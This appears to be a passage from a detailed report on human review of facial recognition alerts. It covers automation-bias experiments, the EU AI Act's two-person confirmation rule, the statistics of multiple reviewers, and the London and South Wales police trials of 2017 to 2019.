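| 90.5% | Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | People knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
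| 54.8% | People did not know its accuracy | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The accurate systems helped people, and the bad one did no measurable harm, even when people did not know how bad it was. But with every accurate system, people would have done better on average by always copying its answer.

Most of the shortfall came from people overruling the system when it was right. In the first experiment, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, while the people using it made about 14. Even if they accepted both of the system's errors, they must also have rejected about 12 correct answers. They also did a poor job of catching its errors. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than when people worked alone, though this figure comes from only two pairs.

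Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform the system that was wrong only on easy pairs. People working without the system judged about 96% of those pairs correctly, so anyone who corrected its obvious errors and accepted its other answers would have scored close to 100%. People who saw the system's answers scored 82.9%. Its wrong answers misled some of them even though those pairs were easy, so they were evidently poor at recognising when it needed correcting.

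A follow-up experiment with 160 people used an easier test and a system that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82% when people worked alone to 91% when they used the system, again below the system's own accuracy. Fifteen people got every pair right, so a person using the system can do better than the system alone. People who said they trusted the system improved more than those who did not, but they also correctly judged fewer of the pairs it got wrong, an average of 1.06 out of two compared with 1.33.

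Overall accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of a reviewer, because someone who accepted every answer from that system would score 95% without catching any of its mistakes.

People check matches slightly differently depending on how accurate they believe the software is. Kokje and colleagues gave 94 people answers from a real algorithm that was about 93% accurate, but told them at different points that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. When told 70%, people followed its correct answers slightly less often and caught more of its errors than when told 95%. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Police forces shouldn't give reviewers false figures, but they can choose which true ones to emphasise. In the earlier example, "15% of these alerts are correct" would probably make a reviewer more careful than "the system classifies 99.9% of people correctly".

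All participants in these experiments were volunteers with nothing at stake. Researchers have also observed police operators at work in trials in London and South Wales between 2017 and 2019.

### When mismatches are rare

Half of the pairs in most of these experiments showed different people, but mismatches can be much rarer in real use. Papesh and Goldinger found in 2014 that people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was. People searching luggage likewise miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. The face-matching result supports the prediction that reviewers will accept a larger share of false alerts when nearly all alerts are true.

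*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software helps people when mismatches are rare. The researchers showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. Participants judged each pair alone, then saw a real algorithm's answer and judged the pair again. The algorithm was right about every pair, and the researchers had told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

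The algorithm's answers improved sensitivity by about the same amount in the group that saw its scores and the group that saw only "match" or "mismatch". Nobody got every answer right, although anyone could have done so by copying the algorithm. The group without scores developed a stronger tendency to say "match", and so made more mistakes on the mismatches. People who saw scores changed their minds less when a score was close to the threshold. Those without scores gained the same amount of confidence whether the hidden score was close to the threshold or far from it. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score.

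People also tended to say "match" in the judgements they made before seeing the algorithm's answer for that pair, and this tendency was already strong in the first 40 pairs. A run of "match" answers had apparently changed how people approached the next pair. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer may therefore give less protection than it seems to, at least if they check many alerts in a row.

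Because the algorithm made no errors, this experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch errors. Unlike Mueller and colleagues, Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit from adding scores, but they recorded only "same" or "different" answers, so they could not detect smaller changes in confidence. The Londoners' general trust in AI was unrelated to their accuracy with its help, which also differs from the result with 160 people.

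### Whether to hide the score

Stewart and Kukucka instead recommend hiding the score, at least until the person has made a decision. They asked 149 people to act as examiners in two simulated searches. Each search showed a surveillance image of a real criminal suspect and three similar-looking candidates, all presumably innocent. Participants could choose one candidate or none.

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants gave the face with the highest score an average similarity rating of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But they were no more likely to identify that person as the criminal.

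In the other search, each candidate had a randomly assigned biography. Among participants who chose someone, 51% chose the man with previous convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who was already in prison when the crime happened, and 23% the man who had served in the coast guard.

These results don't establish that biographies influence people's choices while scores do not, because the first search used white faces and the second used black faces, which could explain the difference. Many participants were also inattentive. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen, so some may hardly have noticed the scores.

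The result about criminal records matters for live facial recognition because an alert may include the details held with the watchlist image. The officer who approaches the person needs to know about any history of violence, but the reviewer does not need those details to compare the faces and could see them after deciding.

Fingerprint examiners face a similar problem. When Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of computer searches in 2012, examiners spent longer on whichever print appeared at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Stewart and Kukucka suggest shuffling lists of faces too, and having a second person check each decision without knowing the first person's answer. They also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died, so that picking one is an obvious mistake.

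The conflicting advice about scores comes partly from the kind of score each team used. Stewart and Kukucka used random scores, which could only mislead people. Mueller and colleagues used real scores from an algorithm that made no errors. They recommended showing the scores because people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more biased towards "match" and too confident about close cases.

Hiding the scores makes sense for a retrospective search. Staff can compare the faces in random order, record a decision, then look at the scores and record any change of mind. Hiding the score of a live alert achieves less, because the reviewer still knows that the software found a match. Showing that the score barely passed the threshold could make the reviewer appropriately cautious. A police force could partly conceal the software's answer by mixing in pairs of strangers, so that a pair on the screen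 would not necessarily be one the software had matched.

### Combining independent judgements

Combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's score can improve accuracy if the two are produced independently. Phillips and colleagues reported in 2018 that averaging a facial examiner's judgement with an algorithm's score was more accurate than using either alone. In this method, called fusion, the examiner does not see the algorithm's score when rating how likely two photographs are to show the same person, and a formula then combines the rating with the score.

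Reviewers who know the software's answer when deciding whether to accept it are pulled towards that answer, so their judgement adds less new information. They also have to decide how much weight to give their own judgement and the software's, which people do badly. Among Mueller's participants, the correlation between people's estimates of their own accuracy and their actual accuracy was only 0.34. Fusion uses a formula based on past performance to set the weights.

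Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much fusion could add. If two judges make independent errors and have sensitivities *d′*₁ and *d′*₂, the best weighted average of their evidence has a sensitivity of

*d′* = √(*d′*₁² + *d′*₂²)

The ideal way to combine a person's judgement with a system's is to weight each in proportion to its *d′*, a measure of how well the judge tells matches from mismatches. Carragher and Hancock's system was 90.5% accurate, with a *d′* of 2.6, and the people who used it had a *d′* of about 1.6 on their own. Ideal weighting would give 3.1, or about 94% accuracy if both kinds of error were equally likely. The people who saw the system's answers reached only 2.1 to 2.3.

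Real gains would be smaller than this calculation suggests, because people and algorithms tend to have trouble with some of the same faces. The possible gain also shrinks as the software improves. For the 97.6% accurate system, ideally combining its judgments with those of one of these volunteers would raise accuracy only to about 98.4%. An examiner could contribute more, especially one whose mistakes differed from the software's.

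Fusion can take away the reviewer's power to reject an alert. If the software's score is very high, the average may still indicate a match when the reviewer thinks the faces are clearly different. Carragher and Hancock say that any fusion system would need a way for people to flag glaring errors. A simple alternative is to act only when both the software and a reviewer who has not seen its score find a match. This would keep the reviewer's veto and some of the benefit of independent judgments, but it would miss more true matches than a good average would.

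### Older algorithms and newer ones

The software in the passport experiment was good for its time. In a test on 1.6 million police photographs, it put the right person among the top eight faces in about 90% of searches. White and colleagues reasoned that human errors could make the whole system half as accurate as such tests suggested. Algorithms have since improved so much that those used by Carragher and Hancock and by Mueller and colleagues made no errors on the test pairs.

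That progress makes the old estimate of overall accuracy out of date, but the finding that people struggle with lookalikes still holds, because better software does not make reviewers better at comparing faces. It raises fewer false alerts, but those that remain may involve very close lookalikes, such as identical twins, whom both people and algorithms still fail to tell apart. Mismatches also become rarer, which makes reviewers more likely to miss them.

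Better software also gives the reviewer more true matches to reject by mistake. The Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 included ten false ones. Howard's volunteers accepted 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones. A reviewer with those rates would remove seven or eight of the ten false alerts but reject about 580 true ones. Police reviewers should do much better, because the volunteers saw pairs chosen to be difficult. But even a reviewer who accepted 99% of true alerts would reject about 21 of them and could remove at most ten false ones.

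Kokje and colleagues note that even the best systems struggle with low-quality or badly lit photographs. A person checking the matches may have more of the software's errors to correct, but poor images also make the comparison harder for people.

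## The European rule that two people must confirm a match

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, includes a rule that two people must confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by their faces or other bodily characteristics, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. This includes live facial recognition and most retrospective face searches of camera footage. The rule does not apply until December 2027, and national law can exempt the police from it.

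### Oversight of high-risk systems in general

The Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, so the general duties in Article 14 apply as well as the two-person rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Most of the duties apply to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

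They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual and an hour of training satisfy this requirement, because Article 14 sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept false alerts and does not require anyone to measure how often they do. Awareness alone is a weak remedy. In Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment, wrong labels misled people even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

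A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests a more useful measure, a "forced error mode" that tests future users' judgement and their possible overconfidence in the system. For face alerts, this could mean planting pairs of similar-looking strangers among the real alerts. The guide's worked examples are a welfare payment system and an insulin pump, so a police force or shopping centre would have to work out the details itself.

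Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Reviewers need authority because a rejection has no effect if a colleague can ignore it. Competence is harder to establish without a test, since the Australian passport staff, who compared faces as part of their job, did no better than untrained people.

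Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

### Two separate confirmations

Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They must have the competence, training and authority that the Act requires for oversight in general.

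"Separately" could mean that each reviewer compares the faces without knowing the other's answer, or only that each makes their own check, even if the second person can see that the first has said yes. Article 14 does not specify which. The Act's preamble gives some guidance, though a recital explains a law and cannot create duties by itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page, the two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, one of them may be the person operating the system, and the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Under the recital, it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

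A log of that kind can prove that two people pressed a button, but not that they looked carefully. It is evidence that they judged independently only if the software hides each answer until both are in. The Act does not govern the procedure for immigration officers at British ports, which also has two people check each match. Under that procedure, the second person receives a match only if the first has already accepted it. A deployer could probably do the same and claim to comply with the Act.

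Hiding the reviewers' answers from each other need not slow them down. If each check takes ten seconds, two reviewers need 20 seconds when they work one after the other, but ten when they work at the same time on separate screens, or slightly more if one is slow. The main extra cost is a second member of staff.

### The exemption for police and borders

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption has to come from a law, so a police force cannot exempt itself. The only justification given in the recital is "the specificities" of these areas. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the authorities, so a private contractor scanning faces for the police might also be exempt.

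The exemption could remove the second check from some of the matches where a mistake would be most dangerous. The Act allows police to use live biometric identification in publicly accessible places for only three purposes, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) summarise: searching for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. Someone the software mistakes for a terrorist may face armed officers. The best argument for letting one reviewer decide is that a real attacker may be seconds away from hurting people. That argument is much weaker for retrospective searches, where the police usually have hours or days.

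For retrospective searches, Article 26 forbids police to take any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output, even if national law drops the second reviewer. It does not specify what else the decision must be based on. An officer who looks at the same two photographs and agrees with the software adds a human judgement but no new evidence.

### When the rule takes effect

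The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A high-risk system already on the market or in use before that date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore install face recognition in 2027 and never have to follow the two-person rule, if other law allows the system and its design does not change significantly.

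### Alerts outside the rule

The Act limits the two-person rule to systems intended to identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The rule does not cover most other alerts from cameras and microphones.

| Alert | Does the two-person rule apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by's face matches a watchlist | Yes, unless exempt | Identifies people who take no active part |
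| Face from stadium footage matches a database after a fight | Yes, unless exempt | The same |
| Face at a stadium gate matches a list of banned fans | No | Visitors actively present themselves to the camera |
| Person in a red scarf, or a car's number plate | No | No biometric data |
| Suspicious object in a station | No | No biometric data |
| Person on a railway track | No | Detects a person without identifying anyone |
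| Aggressive posture or angry crowd | No | Counts as emotion recognition |

These classifications come from the European Commission's draft guidelines and the examples on its *Biometrics* page, and courts could read the Act differently. Gunshot microphones are not among the examples, but they should fall outside the rule for the same reason as object detectors, since the sound of a gunshot is not biometric data.

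Emotion recognition is still high-risk, so a system that flags aggressive posture is subject to Article 14's general duties. Behaviour detection that infers no emotion, such as an alert about someone on the tracks, may escape even those. (France has written separate rules for its own trials of behaviour detection.)

The stadium gate is the strangest case, because the reviewer's task there is the same as in live facial recognition. The draft guidelines treat a fenced area at a public event the same way, even if the list contains suspected terrorists, as long as visitors know about the check and deliberately face the scanner. That cooperation may produce better photographs, but it does not protect a visitor who looks like someone on the list.

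### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that each of two reviewers accepts 40% of false alerts. If their decisions are independent, both will accept 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their decisions are correlated, the share that both accept is

*P*(both accept) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each reviewer's acceptance rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers accept 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 28%.

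The same formula gives the number of true matches lost. The table uses the earlier example of 18 true alerts and 100 false ones, and assumes that each reviewer accepts 95% of true alerts.

| Review | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 17.1 | 40 | 30% |
| Two, independent | 16.2 | 16 | 50% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 16.7 | 28 | 37% |
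| Two who always agree | 17.1 | 40 | 30% |

An independent second reviewer spares 24 people a mistaken approach but loses about one wanted person. If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer spares only 12 people, because that reviewer accepts 70% of the false alerts that the first one let through.

Two reviewers' errors can be correlated like this even if they never speak to each other, because some pairs of faces are harder to tell apart than others. Suppose that half of the false alerts involve close lookalikes, which any reviewer accepts 75% of the time, and the other half involve people who look clearly different, which any reviewer accepts 5% of the time. Each reviewer then accepts 40% of false alerts overall. Both accept 56% of the lookalikes and almost none of the others, so 28% of all false alerts pass both reviews. Separating the reviewers would not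 change this, but a second reviewer with different strengths might help, as might a different kind of evidence, such as height or a tattoo.

The rule can lose many more true matches. If two independent reviewers each accepted 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones, as Howard's volunteers did on difficult pairs labelled "same person", both would accept only 6% of false alerts and 52% of true ones. Together they would confirm about nine of the 18 wanted people, compared with 13 for a single reviewer.

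When the software is very precise, the second check is hard to justify on numbers alone. The Metropolitan Police had 2,067 true alerts and ten false ones in 2024–25. A first reviewer who accepted 95% of true alerts and 40% of false ones would let four of the ten false alerts through. An independent second reviewer with the same rates would stop two or three of those four but would also reject 98 more true matches. A legislator could still prefer the second check, particularly if a person whose match was rejected will probably pass another camera and could be matched then.

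### Pairs, crowds and unanimity

Face-matching experiments give some support to using more than one person. In *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, White, Burton and colleagues (2013) combined the answers of people who had judged the same pairs of faces alone. The combined answers were more accurate than those of a typical individual, and larger groups did better.

In *Unfamiliar face matching* (2015), Andrew Dowsett and Mike Burton had people work in pairs. Pairs were more accurate than individuals, mainly because the weaker partner improved. The weaker partners were still more accurate than before when they later worked alone, so a deployer could use paired work as training, however it reviews live alerts.

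Neither experiment tested the European rule, which requires two separate answers and treats a single "no" as final. Combining many people's answers can correct both kinds of mistake, because the majority can outvote someone who wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a match, but the European rule can correct only wrong acceptances. Dowsett and Burton's pairs also worked together, which the rule would forbid if "separately" is read strictly.

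Unanimity also wastes information, since a reviewer who is barely convinced counts the same as one who is certain. In the example above, each reviewer has a *d′* of about 1.9. If their errors were independent and a formula averaged their ratings, their joint *d′* would be about 2.7. Averaging would then let through about 8% of false alerts, compared with about 16% for two independent yes-or-no reviewers, with both methods accepting 90% of true matches. But averaging would be hard to reconcile with Article 14(5), which requires two confirmations, because a high average might include one reviewer who thought the faces did not match.

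### When someone else is also checking

A second reviewer can make the first one less careful. People put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training that focused on automation bias made participants less likely to follow contradicted instructions, an error that resembles accepting a false alert, but did not reduce missed events. This supports the Act's emphasis on awareness more than the face-matching result does, although the training was aimed at particular errors.

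Dietlind Cymek studied shared monitoring more directly in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who knew that a partner was monitoring the same automated process checked it less than people who had sole responsibility. If both people check less, the second adds less safety. The formula above leaves out this loss because it holds each reviewer's acceptance rate at 40%. If sharing the job raised each rate to 55%, two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would both accept 43% of false alerts, slightly more than the 40% that one careful reviewer would accept.

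A reviewer may rely on the first check even when a machine does it. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people looked for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected and marked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working alone found an average of 4.2, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. Apparently the second group paid less attention to what they were looking at, so timing reviewers or tracking their eyes would not necessarily reveal that one has started to rely on the other.

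Personal responsibility may counteract some of this. In another experiment from 2000, *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The logs mentioned in the recital could help if they named each reviewer and someone later checked whether the decisions were correct.

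### Does requiring oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems by giving a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors blame an algorithm's mistakes on the person supervising it.

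Two confirmations could strengthen that false sense of security. In the correlated example, the police would still approach 28 people by mistake, but the log would record that two trained reviewers had separately verified each of those matches. A court or complaints body might trust that record more than it should.

Under Green's proposal, an agency could use an algorithm only after it had justified using one at all, produced evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and given the public a chance to review and reject the plan. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to prepare for oversight in advance, but Article 14 does not require them to show that reviewers catch a given share of errors.

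Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and wants institutions designed to account for this. His *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) borrows from democratic constitutions, which limit officials' power because they might be incompetent or act in bad faith. Laux argues, among other things, that overseers should justify their decisions, serve limited terms, decide collectively and work transparently. The two-person rule is a small example of collective decision-making, and his other principles would address some of its weaknesses. For instance, rotating reviewers would stop two colleagues from getting into the habit of trusting each other's answers.

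Laux is also one of the many co-authors of a more optimistic work, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In it, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that oversight fails easily and that a bad design can leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But they think careful organisation can make oversight effective, by which they mean that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Gaube and colleagues mainly propose dividing the work into layers. For face alerts, one reviewer would reject individual matches in real time. Someone else would look at weeks of results and might notice, for example, that one badly lit camera produced most of the false alerts, then have it moved or its threshold raised. A third layer would enforce the legal rules. This answers part of Green's objection, because people in the second layer can fix faults in the software that reviewers would otherwise have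 to catch one by one. But the proposal is a framework and a research agenda, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what conditions make oversight effective.

Green and his critics disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green would keep an agency from using the system until the agency has shown that its oversight works, whereas the AI Act allows the system to operate once the required measures are in place. For face alerts, a deployer could get much of the missing evidence cheaply by showing two reviewers the same 200 planted pairs of lookalikes, mixed in with true matches. If each reviewer accepted 80 of the lookalike pairs, both would accept about 32 of the same pairs if their errors were independent, and about 56 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

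## The London and South Wales facial recognition trials, 2017 to 2019

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were the first forces to run long public trials of live facial recognition. University researchers sat with the reviewers in vans and control rooms and recorded the reviewers' decisions. The forces were looking for real suspects, so the researchers did not know in advance which alerts were correct, whereas in a laboratory they would have known. But they saw things that the laboratory experiments had left out, such as broken radios and officers who set off after someone before the reviewers had decided.

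### Forty-two alerts in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, covers the last six of the force's ten deployments, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The software raised 46 alerts across those six. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before officers were ready to respond, and a repeat alert about someone the police had already stopped that day.

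Officers rejected 16 of the remaining 42 alerts and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 matches were incorrect and eight were correct.

| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped wrongly | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
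| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Review therefore raised precision from 19% (eight of 42 alerts) to 36% (eight of 22 stops). Excluding the four people lost in the crowd, precision before review was 21%. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers rejected 16 of the 30 known false alerts (53%) and accepted the other 14 (47%). Howard's volunteers accepted only 25% of mismatched faces labelled "same person", though they saw different faces and worked in much calmer conditions.

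Nobody checked the identities of the people flagged in the 16 alerts that officers rejected, so some of those alerts may have been correct. A few were clearly false, including two in which the software had matched people of different sexes. But if six of the 16 were correct, the officers did no better than if they had rejected alerts at random.

The reviewers in the van rejected at least one correct match. In that case, in Romford, officers on the street stopped the person anyway and arrested them, so Fussey and Murray count the alert as credible. In Soho, a reviewer was beginning to think that two faces were too different in age to match, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the right person. If all the officers had waited for the reviewers' decisions and followed them, the police might have made six correct stops instead of eight.

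A correct match did not always mean the police still wanted the person. One of the eight people was on the watchlist only because the list was out of date, and officers let that person go. Another said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist, but officers arrested them for a lesser one. One of the 14 mistaken stops also ended in an arrest, because a fingerprint check showed the police wanted the person for something else.

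The two research teams later compared their results in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021). Its London table totals 43 alerts, one more than the 2019 report, with 27 judged credible and nine correct. The extra alert is from the January deployment in Romford and is apparently the repeat that the 2019 report left out. The figures above follow the 2019 report.

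### What a higher threshold would have done

The Metropolitan Police kept the threshold at 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. Fussey and Murray list the scores for Soho and Romford, where officers made eight correct stops and nine mistaken ones. Seven of the 37 alerts there scored 0.61 or more. Six led to correct stops, and officers rejected the seventh. All nine mistaken stops came from alerts scoring 0.60 or less.

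A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented every mistaken stop at those four deployments, but also two of the eight correct ones. With the threshold at 0.55, the reviewers let through more false alerts than true ones. The 0.61 figure was chosen after seeing the results, and it might not separate another 37 alerts as well. Still, the force could probably have avoided many of the wrongful stops by raising the threshold.

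### Reviewers who rarely said no

Officers accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, when the system matched a passer-by with a much older woman. They rejected 16 of the last 35 alerts, including that one.

Senior officers had said at every briefing that an alert alone did not establish anyone's identity. But one briefing also described the software as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Someone who believes that has little reason to look closely at the pictures, and the laboratory experiments had already shown that people readily defer to a computer's answer.

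Boredom may have made officers more likely to accept alerts. At the second Stratford deployment, the software raised only one alert in ten hours. After hours of tedium, the control room suddenly became busy, and officers accepted the alert, which was false. Fussey and colleagues suggest that after a long wait, officers welcome an alert because it gives them something to do. One alert cannot establish this, and Fussey and Murray recommend measuring whether officers accept more alerts after long quiet periods.

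### The presumption to intervene

Reviewers in the control room or van were supposed to compare the faces and, if they found the match credible, radio a description to officers on the street. But they sometimes radioed the description while they were still deciding. This gave them time to think without losing sight of the person, but each time officers tried to make a stop, even when the reviewers eventually decided against the match. Fussey and Murray call this tendency to act before or despite the reviewers' decision a "presumption to intervene".

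When reviewers could not agree about an alert, officers in London went ahead with the stop, while officers in South Wales sometimes did not.

At the last Romford deployment, officers on the street also had handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the van. The force intended these partly as a second check, so that an officer could compare the picture with the person and call off a mistaken stop. But these officers followed every decision to stop someone, and often overruled decisions not to. The devices also listed possible matches that scored below the threshold, which the reviewers in the van did not see.

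Officers with handhelds made the final decision in at least five stops, two of them correct and three wrong. In one of the wrong stops, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. Reviewers in the van also rejected the match, but only after the officers had stopped him.

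Adding a second reviewer can lower precision if either reviewer alone can order a stop. The European rule requires two people to approve an alert, whereas in Romford one person's approval was enough. For example, if two independent reviewers each accept 95% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, 16% of false alerts lead to a stop when both must agree, and 64% do when either can order one. With 18 true alerts and 100 false ones, precision is 50% when both must agree and 22% when either is enough, compared with 30% for a single reviewer.

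Police lose hardly any true matches when they act on either person's judgement. Both correct stops in Romford led to arrests, although the staff in the van had rejected one of the matches and were still considering the other. A force might accept more mistaken stops in return when looking for someone about to commit a violent attack. The Metropolitan Police do not seem to have chosen this trade-off deliberately, since they had described the handheld devices as an extra safeguard.

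### Seconds to decide

In Stratford, officers stood under the cameras or a few metres behind them. Anyone who triggered an alert would walk past the officers within seconds, so the reviewers had to decide almost at once. Placing officers further away gives reviewers more time but makes it easier for the person to disappear.

Even officers standing close by could not always reach a matched person in time. In the single alert on the second day in Stratford, the software matched a woman to a suspect in serious firearms offences, but she went into the busy shopping centre before officers could reach her. She was later found on security cameras and turned out to be the wrong person.

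Fussey and Murray would prioritize time for review over ease of interception, because most of the alerts were wrong. Police could also use that time to watch someone without approaching, provided everyone understood the difference between an instruction to watch and an instruction to stop.

Faulty equipment used up much of the available time. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed just as a reviewer accepted an alert, so he chased the man himself for almost the length of Leicester Square before catching him. He had stopped the wrong person, as the man on the watchlist had moles on his face and eyes of a different colour. Both differences were visible on the screen, but the reviewer had accepted the alert almost instantly.

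The cameras took close-up pictures of faces, but officers looking through a crowd rely on clothes. One man in Soho triggered an alert as he passed through the bottom of the picture, with only his face in view. The reviewers could tell their colleagues only that he was in his twenties and blond, and nobody found him among the Christmas crowds. In Cardiff, reviewers could not understand how a suspect had vanished so quickly, because the bicycle he was riding was outside the frame.

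### South Wales and the Champions League final

South Wales Police began on a much larger scale, at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, report that the software raised 2,632 alerts in four days. Reviewers judged 78 of them (3%) correct, and police made one arrest.

Many of the false alerts came from poor watchlist pictures. The force had gathered about 1,200 images, some from Spanish, Italian and other European police, and some from social media or surveillance. People in them were smiling, squinting or tilting their heads, which changes the facial measurements the software takes. Fifteen people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all the alerts, and 13 of them had pictures taken outside the controlled conditions of a police custody suite. Removing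 the 15 from the watchlist would have spared the reviewers hundreds of alerts.

The threshold of 0.55 was also too low for such a crowd. More than 1,600 of the alerts scored 0.57 or less, and reviewers became bored and frustrated as they worked through them. The computers froze, and one alert arrived 90 seconds after the camera had taken the picture, by which time someone walking at an ordinary pace would have been about 125 metres away.

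After the final, the force used only good custody photographs and raised the threshold. It also introduced a better algorithm in the autumn. Results at later events still varied greatly.

| Event | Alerts | Judged correct by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, May–June 2017 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, September 2017 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match, October 2017 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
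| Autumn rugby internationals, 2017 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Liam Gallagher concert, December 2017 | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Six Nations rugby, February–March 2018 | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Stereophonics concert, March 2018 | 5 | 0 (0%) |

The concerts produced so few alerts that the 0% and 100% figures mean little. The larger events differed in crowds, lighting and watchlists as well as software, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. Some faces were also prone to false matches whatever the settings. At the boxing match, the software wrongly matched one woman with nine different people.

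These percentages are not comparable with the 19% in London, because the South Wales researchers called an alert a "true positive" if the reviewer thought it was correct, whether or not anyone checked the person's identity. By the time of the Six Nations matches, the force had introduced a logbook with a column for the outcome, which provides some evidence of how often the reviewers were right. Of the 22 alerts that reviewers accepted, five led to confirmed matches and arrests, and seven led to stops of the wrong person. The logs give no clear outcome for the rest.

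Reviewers were right in five of the 12 cases where the outcome is known, or 42%, close to the 36% in London. Even if every unclear case was a correct match, only 15 of the 48 alerts were correct, or 31% instead of 46%, unless reviewers also rejected some correct alerts.

Earlier logs were less complete, and over the whole evaluation reviewers recorded no clear decision for about a quarter of the alerts. The first reviewers had about three hours of basic training, mostly on how to use the software, and those who joined later learned from people who had already done the job.

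The trainers had told reviewers to judge the faces and ignore the similarity scores. Fussey and colleagues saw reviewers read out high scores anyway, and in London officers sometimes decided to make a stop because the score was high. Relying on the scores may have been reasonable, since they separated correct stops from mistaken ones well in Soho and Romford. But a reviewer who accepts a match because of its score adds little to the score threshold the system already applies.

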